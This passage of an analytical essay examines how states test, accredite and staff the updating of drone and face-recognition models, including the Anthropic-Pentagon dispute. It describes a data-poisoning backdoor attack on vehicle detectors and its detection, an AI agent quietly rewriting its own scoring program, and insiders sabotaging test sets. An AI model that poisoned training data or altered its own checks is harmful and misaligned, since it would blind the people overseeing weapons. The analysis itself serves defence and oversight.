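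The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's vision models, has its own accreditation process for models that interpret satellite and drone images. The process began as a pilot in September 2024 and evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models (*NGA Launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot*, 2024). By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them used in Maven, its director said in a speech (Whitworth, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). A year later it was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day process (SpaceNews, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*).

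In the same speech, Whitworth said a field tool called GAMBLER could train a model for a unit's particular needs in "hours or days, instead of months". Ninety days is slow by comparison. In that time, a developer who matched the Navy's six-day updates would produce 15 versions, and an opponent who repainted every 28 days would repaint three times. If accreditation applied only to the version a company submitted, that version would be out of date before the agency approved it.

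Accreditation makes more sense if it covers the developer's methods, as the 2024 announcement suggests. Later versions could then be covered by the same approval if the developer followed the same procedure. But SpaceNews describes the 90-day process as validating algorithms, and it is unclear what a company must do after retraining. An approved procedure can also produce a bad model, for instance if new footage is mislabeled, so each version still needs a test.

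Hegseth took a similar approach to counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Under the memo, approvers should also issue interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reissued the memo in November. Skipping a repeat review is sensible when the change is a new bracket or cable, but nobody can know whether retraining a model has created a new risk, such as mistaking friendly drones for hostile ones, until they have tested it.

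### What lawyers would have to approve

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain and Ukraine are members. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Under the memo on counter-drone weapons, lawyers should generally finish such reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The Navy's best time for a whole update is shorter than 10 days.

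Article 36 doesn't specify whether retraining a model makes a weapon new. An update that lets the model recognise the same trucks in new paint doesn't change the weapon's purpose. An update that adds buses to the targets raises the question the original review had to settle, which is whether soldiers can direct the weapon at military targets and not at civilians. The same question arises if an update meant only for trucks makes the model confuse ambulances with them.

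Lawyers can't find such a fault by looking at a model's millions of internal values, so they depend on test results. They could approve limits in advance, such as a list of targets, a region and a maximum rate of false alarms on civilian vehicles. Software could then check each new version against those limits and send a lawyer only the versions that fall outside them. That would make legal review of weekly updates manageable, provided the tests can measure the false-alarm rate.

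### Three hundred buses without a mistake

Suppose the limit is that a model must mark fewer than 1 per cent of civilian buses as military. If its true error rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of getting n separate buses right in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough buses to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

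The test needs 299 labelled examples of buses, and the model must get every one right. Weekly tests in ten conditions, such as snow, dusk and thermal video, would need about 3,000 labelled examples a week. Labelling them at a minute each would take 50 hours, a little more than one person's working week.

Collecting test pictures is harder than labelling them. Three hundred frames of the same bus are little more useful than one, and pictures of buses in snow have to be taken in winter. The developers also must not have seen the pictures before.

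Demanding a perfect result also rejects many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would get all 299 buses right only 22 per cent of the time. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent would pass in all ten conditions only 5 per cent of the time. Testers can allow one mistake if they use about 470 buses per condition, or two if they use about 630. Testing ten conditions would then take about 4,700 or 6,300 examples a week.

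Testing is expensive because it must show that rare, serious errors stay below a set limit, which takes many examples. Measuring recall takes fewer, because recall is not expected to be near 100 per cent. About 250 trucks are enough to measure a recall of around 80 per cent to within 5 percentage points.

An army can reduce the weekly work by reusing old pictures for conditions that haven't changed. If new paint affects three of the ten conditions, testers need about 900 new examples, or 15 hours of labelling. The old pictures become less reliable each time developers use them to choose between versions, so testers have to replace some regularly.

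### What software can test on its own

A regression test checks that a new version of a program can still do what the old one did. Once people have labelled the test pictures, software can run these tests on a detector without human help. At an assumed 100 pictures a second, it would process 100,000 in about 17 minutes. The tests are good at showing that a retrained model has lost its ability to handle snow or thermal video, but they can't show how it handles paint that appeared after the pictures were taken.

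Software can test a retrained model on current footage by running it and the old model on the same live video. Operators see only the old model's detections until the comparison is over. A person then has to label only the cases where the models disagree, because only those can make one more accurate than the other. Suppose the models classify 10,000 vehicles and disagree on 200, and the labels show that the new model was right about 140 of those and the old one about 60. The new model is therefore more accurate by 80 vehicles in 10,000, or 0.8 percentage points. However, the comparison doesn't reveal errors that both models make. If neither detects a truck under a net, the person labelling won't see it.

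Software can also generate test scenes. If the model misses a rendered truck seen from behind, an engineer can investigate that specific failure. A high score on rendered scenes is much less informative, since Malizia and colleagues' landmine detectors did far worse on real images than on generated ones.

An agent could write all these test programs, but the Pentagon requires a person to check them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a policy in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code, including automated tests, as unverified. This code must be reviewed as rigorously as code people write, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These rules should stop an agent from rewriting its own scoring program without anyone noticing. They help less with the retrained model itself, because a reviewer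 can't read a model's internal values the way they can read a script.

### Errors that an opponent plants in the training data

If retraining runs automatically, an opponent may try to corrupt the training data instead of hiding from the finished model. They could add a distinctive patch to some training pictures and change their labels, so that the model learns to connect the patch with the wrong answer. The model would then work normally except on vehicles with that patch. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested both this attack and a way to detect it, using 1,456 public pictures containing 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

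The attack worked poorly. With 20 per cent of the training pictures altered, the patch made the detector report the wrong class in at most 10 per cent of attempts. With 30 per cent altered, the success rate ranged from 17 to 39 per cent, depending on the detector and the size of the patch. The highest success rate, 52 per cent, required altering 40 per cent of the pictures. Altering that many also lowered the detector's F1 score on clean pictures from 94 to about 72, a drop that an ordinary regression test would catch. The detectors also made many of the same mistakes on pictures without a patch, so some of the attack's apparent success probably came from the wrong labels alone.

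To find altered pictures, Liezenga and colleagues trained a network to compress ordinary photographs and rebuild them. The network is worse at rebuilding unusual patterns such as the patch. Their program, AutoDetect, measures the rebuilding error in every small square of a picture and flags the picture if the largest error is far above the usual range for clean ones. On the military pictures, it rated a randomly chosen altered picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.2 per cent for the best rival tested there.

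The 94 per cent figure doesn't mean the program finds that share of altered pictures without false alarms. Half of the test pictures had a patch, and the share in a real collection would be much smaller. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pictures are altered, and the program finds 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the clean ones. It would flag 800 altered pictures and 9,900 clean ones. At 10 seconds each, a person would need about 30 hours to sort them. Software that deleted every flagged picture might also delete those of the zebra-striped trucks, because their pattern is unusual too, and the new model needs those pictures most.

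AutoDetect also can't find errors that don't involve altering the image. For example, a frame of a mannequin beside a mock gun could be mislabeled "gun team" without any digital alteration. Someone needs other information to know that the label is wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If fresh labels are scarce, testers can try to estimate a retrained model's accuracy without them. Averaging the model's confidence tends to overestimate its accuracy when conditions change. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a better method, average thresholded confidence. It uses old labelled pictures to set a confidence threshold, then estimates accuracy by counting how many new pictures the model classifies with confidence above that threshold.

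Ten pictures are enough to show the steps. Suppose a model classifies ten old, labelled pictures with these confidences:

0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.77, 0.70, 0.58, 0.52

The labels show that eight of the ten answers are right, so the program places the threshold where eight confidences lie above it. Any value between 0.58 and 0.70 will do, such as 0.64. The eight above the threshold needn't be the eight correct answers, because only the number has to match. The model then classifies ten new pictures without labels:

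0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.74, 0.69, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.55, 0.51

Six of the ten confidence scores are above 0.64, so the estimated accuracy is 60 per cent. Averaging the scores would have given an estimate of 70 per cent. On several standard collections of pictures, Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

The method assumes that the link between confidence and correctness stays roughly the same. That is reasonable for fog, which usually lowers both. But Garg and colleagues also proved that without some assumption about how the data has changed, estimating a model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model, so no method can work for every kind of change.

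Without labels, no formula can reliably estimate a model's accuracy if the pictures don't show which objects are real. For example, a drone films 100 objects on Monday, and the model reports all of them as trucks. Ninety are real trucks and ten are dummies. On Tuesday it films 100 objects that look exactly the same, but only 40 are real. A formula receives the same pictures and confidence scores on both days, so it must give the same estimate of accuracy. An estimate of 90 per cent would be right on Monday but wrong by 50 points on Tuesday. An estimate of 65 per cent would be wrong by 25 points on both days.

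Unlike the weather, an opponent builds decoys, and any decoy that the model confidently accepts breaks the link between confidence and correctness, even if the opponent doesn't know which estimation method the army uses. Detectors are also harder to assess because when one misses a truck completely, it draws no box, so there is no confidence to count. The estimate therefore covers only the boxes that the detector drew, which makes it closer to precision than to recall.

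An army could still use these estimates to spot possible problems. If the estimate falls from 80 to 60 per cent overnight, somebody should look at the pictures. But an estimate that stays at 80 per cent is not enough to justify installing a new version on armed drones.

### When a system marks its own work

The case for automated testing is stronger when it is compared with how carefully people actually check. The officer who accepted Maven's detections one after another wasn't checking them carefully, and a test office with half its former staff can't be expected to study every weekly update. A program applies the same test at any hour and can include rare conditions that a hurried tester would skip. If nobody would otherwise test the update, even a limited automated test is an improvement.

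The danger is greatest when the same system also makes the labels. Suppose a model finds 80 of every 100 trucks, and software uses its detections as labels to train and test the next week's model. That model finds 95 per cent of the labelled trucks and none of the unlabelled ones. Its test reports a recall of 95 per cent, but its real recall is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. If the same thing happens every week for ten weeks, the real recall is:

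0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.48

The model still scores 95 per cent on every weekly test. Real models would probably decline more slowly, because they can recognise some trucks that were missing from their labels. But no amount of testing with the same labels would reveal the decline.

A small amount of human labelling would show how many trucks the model misses. If a person found and labelled 100 trucks in the tenth week, the model would detect about 48 of them, and chance would typically move that result by only 5. The person would have to search randomly chosen video, including stretches where the model had marked nothing. Labels from a second model can also help, but only with trucks that it detects and the first model misses.

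Automated tests therefore seem good enough to reject a bad version without a person, and to approve small updates for familiar conditions. For a new disguise, or a change that could endanger civilians, they need labels from a source that doesn't share the model's mistakes.

### What strikes can confirm

Strike results can be used to test a model. After an attack, a second drone may film burning fuel and scattered ammunition, which suggest a real target, or splinters of plywood, which suggest a decoy. If an army has clear footage of 200 attacks on objects that the model had marked as military trucks, and 180 of them were military trucks, the model's precision in that group is 90 per cent. This figure probably overstates the model's overall precision, because operators tend to attack the objects they are surest about. Fire can also destroy the markings that distinguish an army truck from a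 civilian one.

Strikes provide almost no information about recall, because an army doesn't attack trucks it hasn't noticed. They are also an unacceptable way to measure danger to civilians. Showing that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks hit civilian vehicles would take about 300 attacks with known results, none of which hit a civilian vehicle. If the true rate were 2 per cent, the army would hit about six civilian vehicles in those 300 attacks.

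Another sensor gives better evidence about recall. If a ground radar detects 50 trucks on a road and the drone's model marks 30 of them, the model's recall on those trucks is 60 per cent. That figure overstates its recall on all trucks if the ones the radar misses are also the hardest for the camera to see, perhaps because they are parked among trees. Intelligence about supplies can expose this error. If the model marks hardly any trucks while the enemy's guns keep firing as many shells as before, an analyst has good reason to check whether the model is missing the trucks that deliver them.

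## How few people could keep a state's perception models current

Even with automated testing, a few people must supply independent labels and decide which versions to install. They do not need to know how to retrain a model. Many police forces that use face recognition employ nobody who can, because they buy the software and its updates from a vendor. In the spring of 2020, people began wearing masks against COVID-19, which covered many of the facial features this software compares. The vendors' response is a useful test of whether a state can have a model repaired without employing the people who repair it.

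### Masks drawn on millions of photographs

Face recognition software converts two photographs into lists of numbers and reports a match if the lists are similar enough. It can miss a genuine match or wrongly match two different people.

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, measured how masks affect face recognition for NIST, the US government's standards institute. They used 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic to compare photographs from immigration applications with pictures of the same people at the border. The government already knew who each traveller was, so the 6.2 million images came with labels. The researchers added the masks digitally, so they didn't have to photograph anyone wearing one.

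Researchers set each face-recognition algorithm to wrongly match two different people at most once in 100,000 comparisons. The best algorithms then missed about 0.3 per cent of genuine matches without masks, and about 5 per cent with a mask that reached almost to the eyes. Some other algorithms missed fewer than 1 per cent without masks but 20 to 50 per cent with them.

That was in July, and by November Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, had tested 65 newer algorithms. The median share of missed matches had fallen by about a quarter, and a few developers had cut theirs tenfold. The table gives the share of genuine matches missed when the traveller wore a wide, light-blue mask of medium height.

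| Developer | Earlier version | Missed | Later version | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | October 2019 | 64.7% | July 2020 | 5.4% |
| Fujitsu's research centre | February 2020 | 50.5% | September 2020 | 4.3% |
| iQIYI | June 2019 | 28.7% | July 2020 | 4.5% |
| Dahua | December 2019 | 17.8% | August 2020 | 6.6% |
| Awidit Systems | September 2019 | 86.4% | October 2020 | 86.7% |
| DeepGlint | November 2019 | 2.4% | – | – |

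Idemia, a French company that also sells to police forces, submitted its new version on 6 July, less than four months after mid-March. Its miss rate roughly halved on bare faces, from 1.1 to 0.5 per cent, but fell to a twelfth on masked ones, so most of the gain on masked faces was specific to masks. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report* credits the general improvement to deliberate training, but NIST did not know which developers had set out to handle masks.

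The submission date shows when the new version existed, but not when customers installed it. Four months was soon enough for masks, because people kept wearing them long after July, but it would have been too slow against people who changed their disguise every month.

### Waiting for an update or switching vendor

A police force with a maintenance contract could have received Idemia's repair without employing anyone who worked on it. A customer of Awidit Systems would have waited until October for a version that was no better on masks and worse on bare faces. Switching vendor could have been faster than waiting. DeepGlint's model, the best on this mask, predated the pandemic, and so did three of the ten best. But DeepGlint is Chinese, and some governments would not let their police buy from it.

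Police work is harder than these tests. The travellers faced the camera and wanted to be recognised, and the software compared one pair of pictures at a time. A detective may compare one poor picture with a whole database. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a search of 100,000 photographs gives one false match on average. If both pictures showed masks, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches as before. These results are six years old. Current software is probably better, since NIST kept the test open to new entries.

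The studies can't show whether protesters who hid their faces ever prompted an update. Ngan and colleagues mention masks that sellers advertised as defeating face recognition, but tested only plain ones. Software that a vendor trained for pandemic masks would also have got better at recognising masked protesters, even if nobody had asked for that.

### What people would still have to do

Three researchers, with help from colleagues, were able to test 152 algorithms over the two studies because they had access to the government's photographs. Whoever controls the data decides which companies may train on it and which pictures to withhold from outsiders. In Ukraine the defence ministry makes these decisions for more than 30 companies. People still have to set such rules, even if a program enforces them.

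People also have to settle disputed labels, such as whether a bus belongs to the army, which is partly a policy decision. An official who tells labellers to mark every truck on a supply road as military changes what the weapon attacks without editing its software.

Somebody must approve each new version before it goes out, and somebody must hold the keys that let devices accept it. Commonly, the releasing office uses a secret number, the private key, to calculate a signature from the model file. Every drone stores a matching public key, which can check the signature but not produce one. If anyone alters the file, the signature no longer matches and the drone won't install it. An agent that has trained an excellent model still can't put it on a drone unless a keyholder signs it or gives the agent the key.

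The hardest job to automate is noticing a failure that nobody anticipated. No test set of masked travellers existed in early 2020, so every face-recognition algorithm would have passed a regression test. Somebody had to see people in masks, realise that the software might fail, and think of drawing masks on old photographs to test it.

### Five people or fifty

Small makers of drone vision software seldom publish how many people work on their models. KrattWorks has about 70 employees in total, which gives only an upper limit on the size of one company's model team. The work required is a better basis for estimating how many people a state would need.

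In the low case, a force uses five bought models, and each supplier sends an update every quarter. If each version needs 900 new test pictures, labelled at a minute each, and a week of checking, the 20 versions a year take about 1,000 hours, less than one full-time job. One person is too few, because that person may fall ill or resign, and nobody should approve their own work. A team of five would be enough, with two people for data and labels, two for testing and one officer to approve releases. Three of the five could hold keys.

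In the high case, an army faces an active opponent and maintains 20 models for cameras, sonar and sound. Agents retrain every model weekly. The table assumes a 35-hour week and that each model needs as much testing as it would for new paint that affects three conditions out of ten.

| Work | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling new test examples | 900 per model each week, one minute each | 9 |
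| Settling disputed labels | 5 per cent of examples, five minutes each | 2 |
| Checking versions for silent failures | One day per version | 4 |
| Watching for unexpected failures | Two desks, day and night | 10 |
| Controlling the data | – | 6 |
| Repairing what agents can't | – | 6 |
| Approving releases and holding keys | – | 5 |
| Total | | 42 |

Adding a fifth for leave and illness gives about 50 people. The total would be about 41 with 10 models and about 68 with 40, growing more slowly than the number of models because the desks and the data office stay the same size. A reasonable range is 5 to 70 people. These estimates rest on invented workloads and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The high case also assumes that agents can already do the routine training, which no public test has shown for detectors.

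The low figure is small partly because it leaves out the suppliers' engineers. Both figures leave out the drone crews who film the enemy and the radio and hardware engineers who keep drones flying through jamming. An army needs thousands of these crews and engineers, but a ruler could personally choose 50 people to keep the models current.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

In the best-known refusal by engineers, thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which expired the following year, and other companies took over the work.

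The protest changed what Google's own engineers worked on, but a start-up maintained Google's models for Maven, and its engineers had not refused any work. Apple's purchase of the start-up did more to end the models' use than the protest had.

Google's engineers had little power over Maven because the Pentagon could hire others and the project was young enough for replacements to catch up. A wartime refusal by the only team that knew a system might have disrupted the military's work more.

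### Anthropic's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that he could not "in good conscience accede" to its demands over the use of the company's model, Claude, Fortune (2026) reported. Claude is a language model and does not detect objects in video, but the dispute shows how the Pentagon treats a supplier that sets limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says in a court petition that the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

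Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to DW. On this account, the dispute was about who decides. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports.

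The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), reposted by Freedom Bunker, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the petition. He may have meant the company's ordinary terms of service rather than its last offer.

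Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March under two laws, and two courts have reached different results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that one designation had violated the company's freedom of speech. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

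On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the legal test is what a supplier does. It reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block tasks the department considered authorised.

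Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies may use it.

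The refusal had a limited effect. The Pentagon had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI before the February deadline, according to Common Dreams, and Google and OpenAI also agreed to supply models. American forces reportedly kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Michael said in November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". If so, Claude is out of that work after about nine months, but the work continues with other models.

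The appeals court's reasoning might also apply to a company that sells a detector with a built-in limit, such as one that does not mark people in a crowd. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling could apply to every government contractor. If the ruling stands, a vision company can still decline to bid, but it takes a larger risk by selling the Pentagon a model with such a limit.

### Whose refusal would hurt

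Engineers are a check on a state where its models go out of date quickly and few other people can maintain them. Suppose a team stops work just after an update, and a new team needs six months to take over. If the opponent repaints every 28 days, the army's models are out of date for about five of those months. The Navy's dependence on a single software supplier for its mine-hunting models suggests that such gaps can occur even in a rich country.

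The opposite view, that engineers are too few and too easily replaced to stop a state, fits the Google case better. It also fits Ukraine, where dozens of companies can train models on the ministry's footage. Shared platforms make it quicker to hand over the work, and AI agents would make it quicker still.

How much a state needs engineers to keep its perception models current depends largely on how fast the targets change. A tank crew can repaint its tank in half a day. People's faces change much more slowly, so the best face recognition of 2019 would still recognise most people with bare faces today, even without any updates. A government could therefore monitor its own population for years without its engineers, whereas an army at war might need them within weeks. This makes refusal by engineers weakest as a check on domestic surveillance, where many people would most want one.

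A third view is that dependence shifts to suppliers, foreign states and the people who produce the data. The evidence is good for suppliers and foreign states. Police forces depended on vendors for the mask repair, and British companies will be able to train models on Ukrainian footage only as long as Ukraine lets them. Using several suppliers, or models with public weights, reduces this dependence only if the state also has its own data.

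Soldiers and police officers have less power than you might expect from their numbers. Drone crews supply the footage and notice most failures, and they could report fewer failures or label footage carelessly, as some of Maven's first volunteers did. But a drone's video can reach the server automatically, so a crew could withhold it only by refusing to fly, which means refusing to fight. The people whose photographs were used in the face recognition tests had no practical way to refuse, because they had given them to get a visa or cross a border.

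### Why a small team is dangerous to its ruler

A ruler who cuts his team to a few trusted people has fewer to persuade, but each of them can do more damage. The keys show why. Suppose n people hold keys and a drone accepts an update with k signatures. Any k of them can install a sabotaged model. To block every update, enough must refuse that fewer than k are left, which takes n − k + 1 people:

number needed to sabotage + number needed to block = k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

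With five keyholders, the number of signatures needed to install an update and the number of refusals needed to block it always add up to six. If the ruler requires only one signature, an update is blocked only if all five refuse, but any one of them can install a model that ignores his enemies. If he requires all five signatures, nobody can install such a model alone, but any one of them can block an update. He can protect himself better against both dangers only by adding keyholders.

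Keyholders are also unlikely to decide independently. If they did, and each had a 10 per cent chance of refusing an order, an update that took three of five refusals to block would be blocked less than 1 per cent of the time. But an order to use drones against a crowd would reach all five on the same day, and they probably know each other well, so one refusal could make the others more likely.

Quiet sabotage is harder for a ruler to detect than open refusal. A tester who leaves the hardest pictures out of the test set, or an engineer who changes the mix of training images, can make a model worse without the ruler noticing, and the update then reaches every device at once. Because the team is small, a foreign intelligence service would also need to bribe or threaten only a few people. Choosing the team for loyalty may not help, because loyal people can be reluctant to report that the ruler's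 drones are missing their targets. He could have a second team test the models against labels it made itself, but then he would depend on twice as many people.
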